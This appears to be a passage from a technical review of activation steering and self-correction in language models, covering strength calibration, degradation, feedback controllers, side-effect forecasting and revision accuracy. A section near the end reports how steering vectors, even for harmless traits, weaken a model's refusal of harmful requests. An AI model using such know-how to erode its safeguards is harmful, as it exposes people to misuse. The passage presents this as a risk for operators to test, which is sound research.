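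Rescaling every steering vector to length 1 only partly makes strengths comparable across models. Eshraghi and colleagues did this but still chose strengths of 2 to 2.5 for Llama and 30 to 35 for Gemma. The Gemma setting would be more than ten times too strong for Llama, probably because the two models' activations have different lengths at the steered layers. Dividing the length of the added vector by the typical activation length at the layer gives a number that transfers better, though layers may still differ in sensitivity.

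The right strength also depends on the concept. If the vector is the difference between average activations for positive and negative examples, strength 1 moves an activation by the distance between those averages. Rescaling the vector to length 1 discards that distance. If the averages are 4 apart for formality and 12 apart for fear, a push of length 6 overshoots the first gap and covers only half of the second. Keeping the original length gives a sensible starting point for each concept. A separate sweep can then find the strength that produces a chosen effect, such as a 20-point rise in formal answers. The sweep has to be repeated if the layer changes.

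### Why strong steering degrades text

The main explanation for degradation is that later layers learn in training to process only the kinds of activation that earlier layers produce. These activations occupy a small region of the activation space, often called a manifold. Weak steering may leave an activation in or near that region, while strong steering gives later layers input that rarely or never occurred in training.

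Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, turn this account into a formula. They assume that an activation has a validity D, between 0 and 1, which describes how well the later layers can process it. At steering strength m,

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

Here m₀ is the strength at which the activation is closest to the familiar region, L sets how far it can move before validity drops much, and p sets how steeply validity falls. Positive and negative strengths have separate values of all three. The model then predicts two quantities:

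preference = (αm + β)D(m) + b

utility = β′D(m) + b′

Preference is the log ratio of the probabilities of two prepared answers, one with the target concept and one without it. Utility is the log-odds that the model gives either answer. Steering raises preference in proportion to m at first, but loss of validity eventually cancels the gain. The table shows this for m₀ = 0, L = 100, p = 1 and α = 0.5, leaving out the constants β and b.

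| Strength | Validity | Gain in preference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 0.06 | 1.2 |

Strength 20 has the same effect as strength 5 but a quarter of the validity. The effect peaks at strength 10, but the gain over strength 5 doesn't justify the loss of validity.

Xu and colleagues fitted these curves to measurements from Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Most fits had an R² above 0.95, meaning the curve accounted for more than 95% of the variation. This is only limited support for the formulas, because the preference formula has nine adjustable parameters and the measurements follow a smooth curve, so many other formulas would probably fit equally well.

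The formula describes the response to steering vectors fairly well, even on the harder test of predicting new examples. Preference curves fitted to the training examples had an R² of 0.65 to 0.99 on held-out examples in 17 of 18 cases, and −0.14 in the other, which is slightly worse than always predicting the average. Some curves for fine-tuned weights failed badly, with an R² as low as −12.03.

Xu and colleagues don't show that distance from familiar activations causes the decline, because they never measured that distance. They inferred it from the curves it was supposed to explain. They also gave preference and utility separate decay functions, although a single loss of validity ought to affect both. Another problem is that their utility measure falls whenever the model shifts towards a third answer, even a good one.

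The proof by Mishra and colleagues implies that even a tiny, harmless push takes an activation outside the set that prompts can produce. Leaving that set therefore can't by itself be what spoils the text, and the explanation has to depend on how far outside the set the activation goes. A direct test would compare steered activations with a large sample of ordinary ones and check whether distance predicts bad text better than steering strength does.

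### Curvature and sensitive directions

Distance alone can't explain why two pushes of the same length may have very different effects. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* looks at the curvature of a loss that is low when the model is likely to begin its answer with a suitable token, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. The steering Hessian is the matrix of this loss's second derivatives with respect to the steering vector. Its eigenvectors are directions in activation space, and the corresponding eigenvalues give the curvature along them. Moving a distance d in a direction with curvature c adds about

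½cd²

to the loss, on top of any linear change. A shift of 0.2 where the curvature is 100 has the same effect as a shift of 2 where it is 1. Doubling the shift quadruples this part of the change, which may help explain why the usable range of strengths is often narrow. Across 36 combinations of model, task and layer, the largest curvature that the researchers estimated was 50 to 3,727 times the smallest.

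The most sensitive directions, which the paper calls sharp, typically made up only 1% to 5% of the steering vector's squared length, and 2.6% in one test on Llama 3.1 8B. Removing that part reduced the divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token probabilities by a factor of three to four. The vectors corrected this way also steered the target behaviour better than the originals in all 25 generation tests. For instance, a sentiment score for Mistral, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.67 to 0.97. Some of the disruption from strong steering therefore seems avoidable. Estimating the directions took about 40 seconds per layer.

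The paper also claims that the sharp directions reverse the intended behaviour in every condition, but the evidence is weak. It counts the prompts on which the undesired token is more likely than the desired one after steering, without comparing them with the unsteered model. Sharp directions gave rates of 53% to 100%, while random directions gave 60% to 86% in most conditions. The removal experiments are better evidence but also have limits. The researchers estimated curvature at strength 1, from 12 prompts and only the first generated token, then tested generation at strengths of 3 and 5. They measured divergence rather than perplexity, and a text can diverge from the original without being less fluent. Removing more directions is also not always better, since on a sycophancy test with Llama, removing 25 worked less well than removing 5.

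### Limiting the push

A simple safeguard is to restore the activation's original length after steering by multiplying the steered activation by the ratio of the original length to the new one. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, a strength of 4 moved (0.5, 3) to (8.5, 3). Restoring the length gives about (2.9, 1.0). This makes the first number much less extreme, but it also reduces the second number, which steering wasn't supposed to change, from 3 to about 1. Restoring the length can therefore weaken other information in the activation.

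Clamping limits only the component along the steering direction. With an upper limit of 2, the same steered activation becomes (2, 3), with the second number unchanged. But once an activation reaches the limit, raising the strength has no further effect on it.

Eshraghi and colleagues combined length restoration and clamping with a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that the model has already used less likely. On a subset of the Gemma toxicity test, the combination cut perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition by about two thirds. They didn't test the three safeguards separately, and a repetition penalty reduces repetition on its own. They argue that the steering effect was the same with and without the safeguards because they applied steering identically. But length restoration and clamping both change the push, so the improvement in fluency may have come with a weaker steering effect.

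One proposal is to steer only some tokens. For each token, the software adds the steering vector with a fixed probability. On Llama, steering half the tokens kept more than 95% of the reduction in toxicity. The results for Gemma depend much more on the task.

| Probability of steering each token | Reduction in toxicity | Increase in fear |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 0.19 | 0.06 |
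| 50% | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 70% | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Steering 50% of tokens instead of 90% preserved about nine tenths of the effect on toxicity but less than half of the effect on fear. Steering fewer tokens also reduced perplexity and repetition, but steering every token more weakly might have done the same. Eshraghi and colleagues kept the strength fixed in these comparisons. To show that skipping tokens itself helps, they would have to compare the fluency of sparse steering with that of weaker dense steering that has the same effect.

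A second version decides at random, once per response, whether to steer. If it does, it steers only the first 32 or 64 tokens. When the probability of steering is 90%, about one response in ten gets no steering, so this version is a bad choice when every response has to comply, whatever its average effect.

The vector can also be trained to do less damage. Xu and colleagues' training method, SPLIT, widens the gap between the probabilities of the two prepared answers while keeping both answers likely. They tested it on ten concepts, using a score out of 2 that combines the presence of the concept, instruction-following and fluency. SPLIT scored 1.65 on both Gemma and Qwen, compared with 1.06 and 1.00 for vectors made by subtracting averages, and 1.56 and 1.64 for an earlier training method, RePS. With only 80 test prompts, SPLIT's small lead over RePS is weak evidence that it works better.

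*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MISVO, a method that penalizes changes to the model's predictions rather than the size of the steering vectors. MISVO adds a separate vector to the final activation at each position, just before the model computes logits. For each prompt, it repeatedly generates several responses, scores them with a reward and adjusts the vectors. The penalty estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the steered and original token probabilities as half the variance of the changes in the logits, weighted by the original probabilities.

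For example, adding 0.5 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.031. The same change gives a penalty of only 0.0001 if the token's probability is 0.001, and adding 0.5 to every logit gives no penalty. The penalty is a reliable estimate of the true divergence only for small changes. For the token with a probability of 0.5, the true divergence is 0.030 when the logit rises by 0.5, but if it rises by 2, the penalty is 0.5 and the true divergence is 0.33.

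Entesari and colleagues tested MISVO on preference and programming tasks with models of about 1 to 14 billion parameters. It had the highest average reward in six of seven settings, with diversity and coherence similar to best-of-N, which samples many responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. This reward was measured on the best response found during the search, so it doesn't show that a typical response from the final steered model is better. MISVO also needs as many generations per prompt as best-of-N, plus the computation for adjusting the vectors, while a fixed steering vector needs one generation.

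### Controllers that respond to an error

A feedback controller is a closed-loop intervention, so it resets the strength of the push according to an error. If e(k) is the target minus the present value at step k, a proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller applies

u(k) = K_P e(k) + K_I Σ e(j) + K_D [e(k) − e(k−1)]

where the sum runs over all steps up to k. The proportional term responds to the present error, the integral term to the accumulated error, and the derivative term to how fast the error is changing. When the error is shrinking quickly, the derivative term reduces the push and makes overshooting less likely.

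Proportional control alone can settle short of the target. Suppose a quantity x loses a fifth of its value at each step, so its next value is 0.8x + u, where u is the controller's push, and the target is 10. With K_P at 0.3, x settles at 6, where the error of 4 produces a push of 1.2, just enough to replace what x loses. At 10 the error and the push would both be zero, so x would fall again. Raising K_P to 1.7 brings the final value to about 8.9, but x swings above and below that value before settling, and from 1.8 upwards it never settles. An integral term removes the remaining error because it keeps growing until the error is zero, then holds the push that x needs to stay at 10.

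*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) introduces PID Steering, which treats ordinary steering vectors as proportional control and adds integral and derivative terms. Each layer of the model counts as a time step, so the integral term accumulates error from earlier layers and the derivative term compares the error in successive layers. The error is computed from average activations, so it doesn't show whether the steering was too strong for a particular prompt. The classical argument for integral control also assumes that a process has time to settle, but a 32-layer model allows at most 32 steps, and each layer performs a different computation.

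*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering* (2026) uses a linear-quadratic controller, which also works across layers. The controller approximates each layer's effect on small changes in the activation with a linear function. It then chooses the pushes that minimise the squared distance from the target plus a penalty on the squared size of the pushes. Because it uses these approximations, it can account for how later layers will change a push, which a PID controller cannot do.

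In the earlier example with x at 5, a one-step version would minimise

(0.8x + u − 10)² + 0.5u²

The best push is 4, which brings x to 8. The controller stops short of the target because pushing further would add more to the penalty than it would take off the remaining error. Penalizing larger pushes more heavily makes the chosen push smaller. The linear approximation is most reliable near the original activation and least reliable at high strengths, where fluency is most at risk.

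Both controllers feed error back from layer to layer while the model computes a token, not from one token to the next. To correct a text as it is being written, a controller would need to measure the text so far, for example by scoring its formality after each sentence. Without such a measurement, a controller can hit its formality target exactly at every layer while the model writes a formal sentence that is repetitive or false. Only a check of the output would find the fault, because the controller's error would be zero.

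## Unintended changes in other behaviours

Steering can change behaviours that the operator did not intend to change, even when fluency and accuracy stay intact. For example, a vector that makes answers shorter might also remove warnings, and neither perplexity nor a mathematics test would reveal this. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured such side effects in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* by steering one behaviour at a time and scoring 67 behaviours.

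### The cross-effect matrix

The 67 behaviours include showing empathy, giving examples, writing tests for code and refusing risky requests. For each one, Ong and colleagues computed a steering vector from about 50 pairs of prompts and added it at a middle layer of Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They kept a vector only if it significantly moved its target behaviour in the intended direction, which left 52 vectors for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen. They still checked whether the kept vectors had side effects on the behaviours whose own vectors were dropped.

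A side effect can appear only on prompts where the affected behaviour might occur. A request for a poem, for example, gives a model little reason to refuse. The researchers therefore used six sets of 16 prompts: ambiguous requests such as "Book me a flight", coding problems, questions about a document, messages from upset users, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests.

For each vector, they found the widest range of strengths at which the text stayed coherent. They then generated four responses to every prompt at each of five strengths in that range, and a judge model, Gemma-4-31B, scored each response on all 67 behaviours, usually from 1 to 4. For each prompt and behaviour, they fitted a straight line to the scores. If empathy scores 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4 at strengths of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the slope is 0.1. The side effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is the average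 slope over the 96 prompts, multiplied by the width w of the range of strengths:

Δ(i, j) = w(i) × (1/96) Σ slope(i, j, p)

A slope of 0.1 over a width of 4 gives a side effect of 0.4 points from the strongest negative push to the strongest positive one. An operator who steers in only one direction from zero should expect about half of that.

These numbers form the cross-effect matrix, which has a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each scored one. Building the matrix required about 128,000 responses per model. An entry counted as significant if the 96 slopes differed reliably from zero, after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, more than 3,000 tests per model could produce over 150 false positives.

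### How common side effects are

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. Most were modest, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points, although the largest on Gemma-3-4B exceeded one point. The number of side effects varied widely between vectors. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards initiative (making suggestions the user didn't ask for) changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed 9.

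The measurements are fairly repeatable. Matrices from two halves of the prompts had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86, and a second judge from another model family, Qwen-3.6-27B, agreed closely with the first on the responses it rescored (0.93). The evidence from human ratings is much weaker. One of the researchers rated examples of 15 behaviours, starting from a language model's draft ratings, and reached the required agreement with the judge on only four. The matrix is therefore a better guide to what judge models detect than to what readers would notice.

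Other studies also find that side effects are common. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (Adarsh, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored text from three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters on 15 properties, such as formality and use of evidence. Steering significantly changed the property being tested in 424 of 495 tests, or 86%. That figure doesn't show how large the changes were. Perplexity would have been a poor substitute for the separate scores, since its correlation with any of them was at most 0.38.

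Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, found that steering barely affected reasoning, while social behaviours such as flattery and prolonging conversations changed most. The direction of a side effect may also differ between models. When steered to reduce hallucination, Gemma-2-2B became more likely to agree with left-leaning opinions and Llama-3.1-8B with right-leaning ones. The researchers hypothesise that models store many concepts in overlapping directions, so steering along one also affects others.

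Not every pair of behaviours interacts. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports that steering Qwen3.5-9B towards one behaviour brought out a second only after fine-tuning had linked the two. The tests used only ten questions per condition, so they could have missed a weak effect.

### Random-direction controls

Adding any vector to the activations might change behaviour simply by disturbing the model. Testers can check for this by adding a random vector of the same length as the steering vector at the same layer and scoring the same behaviours. In Ong and colleagues' test, random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength. The median significant side effect of steering was about 30 times larger. However, the test covered only six conditions with one random seed, and it doesn't show that random vectors are safe. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong,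 He and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Korznikov and colleagues in which even random directions could weaken refusal.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, use a control that is probably stricter than a random vector. They shuffle the examples between the positive and negative groups before computing the vector. The result has no systematic connection with the concept, but it still comes from differences between real activations. A random vector may point in directions along which activations hardly vary.

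Testing whether a side effect is specific to one steering vector requires comparison with a vector for another real behaviour; a random control isn't enough. If steering towards thoroughness and steering towards initiative both make the model give more examples, the cause is probably something the two vectors share.

### Elaboration and terseness

A single trade-off between elaboration and terseness accounts for about 64% of the variation in the cross-effect matrix in all three models. It runs from responses with unprompted suggestions, examples and background to brief answers with nothing added. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards initiative raised the score for giving examples by 0.91 points, while steering towards minimal answers lowered it by 0.92. What looks to an operator like a dozen side effects may therefore be one change measured by a dozen scores.

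Response length explained at most 19% of the side effects, and their pattern remained after Ong and colleagues adjusted the scores for length. Overlapping definitions of the behaviours don't seem to explain the pattern, because the main pattern in the scores of unsteered text accounted for only about 9% to 10% of the variation.

About half of the significant side effects stayed largely unchanged when the researchers removed the elaboration pattern from the data. These included most of the effects on safety behaviours in the two Gemma models, so a steered Gemma model's safety behaviours could have changed even if its answers have a normal length and level of detail.

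### Effects that reverse

Steering towards one behaviour can strengthen a second, even when steering towards the second weakens the first. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards uncertainty disclosure made it less thorough. This may be because a thorough answer has room for caveats, while an answer full of doubts covers less of the subject.

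Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Chance is unlikely to explain many of these, because when Ong and colleagues repeatedly split the prompts into random halves, both signs held in both halves for 95% to 100% of the pairs.

No symmetric measure of similarity can predict both effects in such a pair. The cosine similarity between the thoroughness and uncertainty vectors is the same in either order, so it gives the same prediction for two opposite effects, and at least one prediction must be wrong. More elaborate symmetric measures have the same problem. The best one tested explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects for behaviours that the researchers had left out when fitting it. Reversals can't be the only reason for this poor result, because at least 74% of the two-way pairs have matching signs, so similarity must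 also fail to explain much of the variation in those pairs.

### Forecasting side effects before steering

Ong and colleagues' forecasting method avoids the symmetry by representing the steered behaviour and the affected one differently. It needs only 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered responses per model and the judge's scores for each response. The researchers record activations at the layer where they would add the steering vector and again four or five layers later.

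From these records they fit a linear probe for each behaviour, a list of weights r that predicts the judge's score from the later activation. They also fit a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. Multiplying a steering vector v by W estimates what the push will look like when it reaches the later layer, and the probe converts that into a predicted change in score:

forecast(i, j) = (W v(i)) · r(j)

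A positive number predicts that steering i will strengthen j, and a negative one that it will weaken j.

Suppose the vectors for thoroughness and uncertainty disclosure are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and W doubles the second number. At the later layer the vectors become (1, 0) and (0, 2). If the probe for thoroughness is (1, −0.5) and the probe for uncertainty disclosure is (0.5, 1), steering towards thoroughness has a predicted effect of 0.5 on uncertainty disclosure, and steering towards uncertainty disclosure has a predicted effect of −1 on thoroughness. Cosine similarity would predict no effect either way, because the original vectors are at right angles.

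To test the method, the researchers left out each behaviour in turn, so that its measured side effects couldn't influence the forecast. They then flagged the 10% of pairs with the largest predicted effects and checked whether the predicted direction was correct. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and measured side effects of each steered behaviour.

| Measure | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
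|---|---|---|---|
| Direction correct, forecast | 68% | 78% | 71% |
| Direction correct, cosine similarity | 66% | 75% | 67% |
| Rank correlation, forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Rank correlation, cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |

Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50% to 58% of the time. The forecast clearly beats that, but its lead over cosine similarity in predicting direction is small enough to be due to chance. Cosine similarity makes its strongest predictions for pairs of very similar vectors, which may seldom have opposite effects. The forecast has a clearer advantage in ranking side effects, and it covers behaviours for which no working steering vector exists.

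The method is less useful for finding the largest side effects. Its flags caught only 18% to 23% of the largest 10% of effects, although the forecast got the direction right for at least 90% of those it caught. How much a behaviour changes depends mostly on how sensitive it is to steering in general. Ranking behaviours by their average sensitivity found large effects more reliably, but measuring that sensitivity requires steering the model first.

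The largest model in the study had 12 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether any of this holds for much larger models. Side effects were less common in Gemma-3-4B than in the other two models, but three models from two families are too few to establish a trend with size. The behaviours with the most side effects also differed between models, so a list of risky vectors from one model may not apply to another.

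### Limiting side effects

Weaker steering usually causes fewer side effects, but it also tends to change the target behaviour less. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models and found that target effects and side effects generally rose together. Siu and colleagues rejected any combination of layer and strength that changed next-token predictions too much on harmless prompts. Dropping this filter made some steering more effective, but often more than doubled the side effects.

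The same study tested conditional steering, which switches on only when a prompt's activations resemble those of known target cases. This usually reduced side effects without weakening the intended effect. It worked poorly for social bias because the relevant prompts were too similar to ordinary ones, so steering switched on too often.

Another approach is to change the steering intervention itself. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) proposes COAST, which uses statistics of the model's activations to estimate which directions are more harmful to disturb, instead of treating them all as equally safe. Adarsh and colleagues add a second vector to counteract a particular side effect, such as a loss of formality. They report that this corrected about 78% of the shifts they targeted and preserved the intended behaviour in about 93% of responses.

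Those figures are probably optimistic. The researchers chose responses whose scores had moved from one end of the scale to the other, and almost any disturbance might move some of these back. They counted the intended behaviour as preserved if the model still preferred the same answer, even if the preference had become much weaker. A second vector may also have its own side effects.

### Loss of refusal

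Steering towards harmless traits can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests, which is the most serious known side effect. Xiong and colleagues found this in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters when they steered the models to answer ordinary requests more readily or to format output as JSON. A model that answers ordinary requests more readily might also answer harmful ones, but formatting output as JSON has no obvious connection with refusal. They propose that both kinds of steering make the model less likely to open its answer with a refusal, and that the opening shapes the rest of the answer.

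Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, offer a geometric explanation. They compared steering vectors with a refusal direction derived from the difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests. In five of six models, vectors pointing against this direction made the model easier to misuse, and vectors pointing along it made misuse harder. The correlations had absolute values of 0.92 to 0.95. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, showed no such relationship.

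In the three models Ong and colleagues tested, the correlation between a vector's similarity to the refusal vector and its measured effect on refusal was between −0.10 and −0.02. The geometric explanation would predict a clearly positive correlation.

The two results don't directly contradict each other. Li and colleagues measured responses to deliberate attempts to defeat refusal, while Ong and colleagues used borderline requests, some of them harmless. The studies also derived their refusal directions from different kinds of examples. Ong and colleagues tested 46 to 51 vectors per model, whereas Li and colleagues seem to have tested only about nine on their smallest model, judging by the p-value they report. A strong correlation across so few vectors could easily weaken with a more varied set.

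Li and colleagues' follow-up suggests that overlap is only part of the explanation. When they removed the part of each vector along the refusal direction, the effect on misuse fell by only about 15% to 25% in the five larger models. They suggest that refusal may involve several directions, or that later layers may recreate the part they removed. In either case, a vector with no measurable overlap could still weaken refusal.

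An operator therefore has to test refusal directly, with and without steering, on both harmful and harmless requests. The test needs harmless requests because a vector that strengthens refusal can also make the model reject legitimate questions, as Li and colleagues observed. Testing a small model is not a safe substitute for testing a larger one. Among the Qwen models from 7 to 32 billion parameters, the same overlap between the steering vector and the refusal direction went with a larger change in vulnerability in the larger models.

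## Letting the model revise its own answer

Unlike a fixed logit bias or steering vector, a response-feedback loop has access to the finished answer, so it can correct a sum in the third line that contradicts the conclusion. In self-correction, the simplest kind of loop, the only feedback is the model's own critique.

The usual procedure comes from Self-Refine, which Madaan and colleagues introduced in 2023. The model writes a draft. The software prompts the same model to criticize the draft, then gives it both the draft and the criticism and prompts it for a revision. The cycle repeats until a stopping rule ends it. Suppose the question is what four $15 tickets cost after a 10% discount. The model first subtracts $10 from $60 and answers $50. In its critique, it corrects the discount to $6, which is 10% of $60, and it then revises the answer to $54. The loop stops if the model finds no fault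 in the next critique.

Implementations differ mainly in the critique and the stopping rule. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) combines critique and revision in one request, asking the model to fix any errors and otherwise keep its answer. It allows up to two revisions and stops early if the answer doesn't change. *FINLFQA* (Long, Hu and colleagues, 2025) asks for a separate critique of answers about company reports, covering completeness, support from the reports, agreement with calculations and use of financial knowledge. It stops when the critique suggests no improvement or after a set number of rounds.

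The best-known challenge to self-correction came from Huang and colleagues (2023), in the same year as Self-Refine. They asked models to find and fix their own reasoning errors without outside feedback, and accuracy tended to fall. The models they tested are now old, but the problem remains, because any revision step that can fix errors can also introduce them.

### Repair, damage and the break-even point

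The repair rate r is the share of wrong answers that revision makes right. The damage rate d is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If the initial accuracy is A,

final accuracy = A(1 − d) + (1 − A)r

Suppose revision corrects 30% of wrong answers (r) and spoils 5% of right ones (d). If a model initially gets 60 of 100 answers right, revision corrects 12 of the 40 wrong answers and spoils 3 of the 60 right ones, so accuracy rises to 69%. If it initially gets 90 right, revision corrects 3 of the 10 wrong answers but spoils an average of 4.5 of the 90 right ones, so accuracy falls to 88.5%. Accuracy falls in the second case because there are fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil.

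Revision raises accuracy only if (1 − A)r is greater than Ad, which rearranges to

A < r / (r + d)

The break-even point in the example is 85.7%. In general, revision improves accuracy only if the repair rate is more than A/(1 − A) times the damage rate, where A is the initial accuracy. That factor is 4 at an initial accuracy of 80%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%.

One way to reduce the damage is to revise only doubtful answers. The software might use the probability that the model gave its answer, or ask the model whether the answer is correct and use the probability of "Yes". If this filter sends a share u of the wrong answers and a share v of the right ones for revision, accuracy changes by

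(1 − A)ur − Avd

If initial accuracy is 90%, a filter that selects 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones for revision turns the loss of 1.5 points into a gain of 1.5 points. This assumes that the repair and damage rates are the same for the selected answers as for the rest. A filter can't help if the revisions repair almost nothing.

### Corrections that only make an answer readable

If the model runs out of tokens before stating its answer, a scoring program can't find a final answer and marks the response wrong, even if the working contains the right number. A shorter revision that finishes and gives that number will then look like a correction.

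Chen and colleagues separate these cases. Their content effect counts repairs minus damage among questions where the program could read both the first and the revised answer. The format effect adds right answers that were unreadable before revision and subtracts right answers that became unreadable. The two effects add up exactly to the change in accuracy. They tested 29 combinations of model, task and prompt, including these:

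| Model and test | Change in accuracy, points | Content effect | Format effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, MMLU | +14.5 | +0.7 | +13.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, MMLU | +10.5 | 0 | +10.5 |
| Gemma-4-12B, MMLU | +4.0 | 0 | +4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, TriviaQA | +3.3 | +3.0 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, MMLU | +8.0 | −2.3 | +10.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, ARC | −2.3 | −5.3 | +3.0 |

The 4B model's revisions didn't change any readable answers on MMLU, although the first column alone makes self-correction look effective there. TriviaQA, which asks short factual questions, was one of the few tests with a real gain. The 0.8B and 2B models changed 4.5% to 20% of their readable answers, and in five of six tests they turned more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct. The comparison covers only four models of different sizes, so it can't establish that size caused the difference.

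The format effect might include real corrections, because an unreadable first answer may also have been wrong. To check, the researchers kept the text of both answers, added a short ending such as "Final answer (a single letter):" and used a hard constraint to force a readable reply. In the six combinations where at least 8% of first answers were unreadable, this removed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and the content effect. The 9B model's gain on MMLU shrank from 14.5 points to 5.3. The remaining points could be real corrections, or the added ending may have given the model another chance to work out its answer.

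Formatting can also make revision look harmful. In an earlier version of the experiment, the prompts often led the models to run out of tokens while revising. Revision lowered the 2B model's accuracy on GSM8K by 21.3 points in that version, but by only 1.7 points with different prompts and higher token limits. On MMLU, the same changes turned the model's 5.3-point loss into an 8.0-point gain.

The paper attributes essentially all of this reversal to formatting, but its results don't fully support that. For the 0.8B model on ARC, a set of school science questions, the content effect went from +4.4 points to −4.7 while the format effect moved the other way. The new prompts must have changed more than readability, although part of the shift may come from a bug in the original scoring program, which sometimes picked out the wrong answer letter.

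Two much larger models, Hy3 and Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, had content effects of exactly zero in all five tests, despite total gains of 8 to 27.5 points. These zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, because the one from the test with the largest gain covers only the 51% of questions for which the program could parse both answers.

Chen and colleagues also tried IoE, a published prompt that tells the model to keep its answer if it is confident and otherwise to update it. In the original study, IoE raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K from 74.9% to 77.1%. When Chen and colleagues used the same wording, accuracy fell from 81.8% to 81.5% for Qwen3.5-4B and from 89.5% to 85.5% for Qwen3.5-9B. The scoring program sometimes misread the output because the prompt requires the final answer to be between pairs of hash marks, which Qwen models also use for headings. The Qwen results don't refute the original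 result, which nobody can now repeat because OpenAI has retired that version of GPT-3.5.

Filtering by confidence added little. Among the models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, even choosing perfectly between each readable first answer and its revision would have gained at most about 3.6 points over always revising or never revising, whichever was better. In the most promising case, a filter tuned on separate questions gained 0.5 points.

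### The error-depth hypothesis

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misreading a problem, which are harder to fix than arithmetic slips. Li gave three older models 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, collected their wrong answers and asked the models to check each step. The last column of the table applies the break-even condition to these results.

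| Model | Initial accuracy | Errors repaired | Repair rate (95% confidence interval) | Break-even damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 5 of 30 | 17% (6–35%) | 1.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.4% | 45 of 168 | 27% (20–34%) | 13.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 43 of 148 | 29% (22–37%) | 12.2% |

The strongest model repaired the smallest share of its errors, but with only 30 errors the difference could easily be chance. The gap was much clearer when the models had up to three rounds of checking and solving again. GPT-3.5 repaired 68% of its errors, Claude 61% and DeepSeek 20%.

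That result fits the hypothesis but doesn't show that the errors differ in kind. A problem that a model with 94% accuracy gets wrong is probably harder than average, whatever kind of mistake the model makes. Some of DeepSeek's 30 "errors" could also be mistakes in the answer key, which a good revision wouldn't reproduce.

There is very little direct evidence about kinds of error. Li reports that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. The models classified their own errors, and no person checked the labels. The percentages for DeepSeek (44%, 33% and 22%) can't come from all 30 errors, since no whole number of errors out of 30 rounds to 44%. They match four, three and two errors out of nine.

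Li tested only wrong answers, so the study gives no damage rates and can't show whether revision would have raised overall accuracy. According to the last column of the table, revision would have lowered DeepSeek's score if it had spoiled just 6 of the model's 470 right answers, while GPT-3.5 could have lost 44 of its 332 and still scored higher than before. This is a good reason not to have a strong model revise its answers, even if the error-depth hypothesis is wrong.

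Recognising an error and repairing it were also largely separate abilities. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong answers as wrong and repaired 27%, while Claude recognised 10% and repaired 29%. Claude may often have reached the right answer by solving the problem again, without identifying what had gone wrong. Earlier work by Tyen and colleagues found that models can correct errors when told where they are. In Li's test the models had to locate the errors themselves, and adding their guesses about the locations to the prompt lowered the repair rate to 16% for GPT-3.5 and 13% for Claude. Li says these hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek repaired 8 errors with them and 5 without.

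### How a wrong draft affects the next answer

Showing a model its old answer may itself make the next one worse. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares fresh attempts at a problem with attempts made after the model has read a wrong solution. The paper defines contextual drag as both the resulting loss of accuracy and the tendency to repeat the structure of the earlier error.

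The researchers tested 11 models on eight sets of problems. The wrong solutions used as drafts came from the three strongest open models on each set, so they were plausible, and the prompt told the model to verify the draft before solving the problem. The researchers kept only problems that those three models sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and sampled 16 answers to each. The table gives results for 13 problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 132 from GPQA. They tested the proprietary models only on competition mathematics because of the cost.

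| Model | AIME, fresh attempt | AIME, after a wrong draft | GPQA, fresh attempt | GPQA, after a wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | – | – |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4% | 61.5% | 66.8% | 49.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 35.7% |
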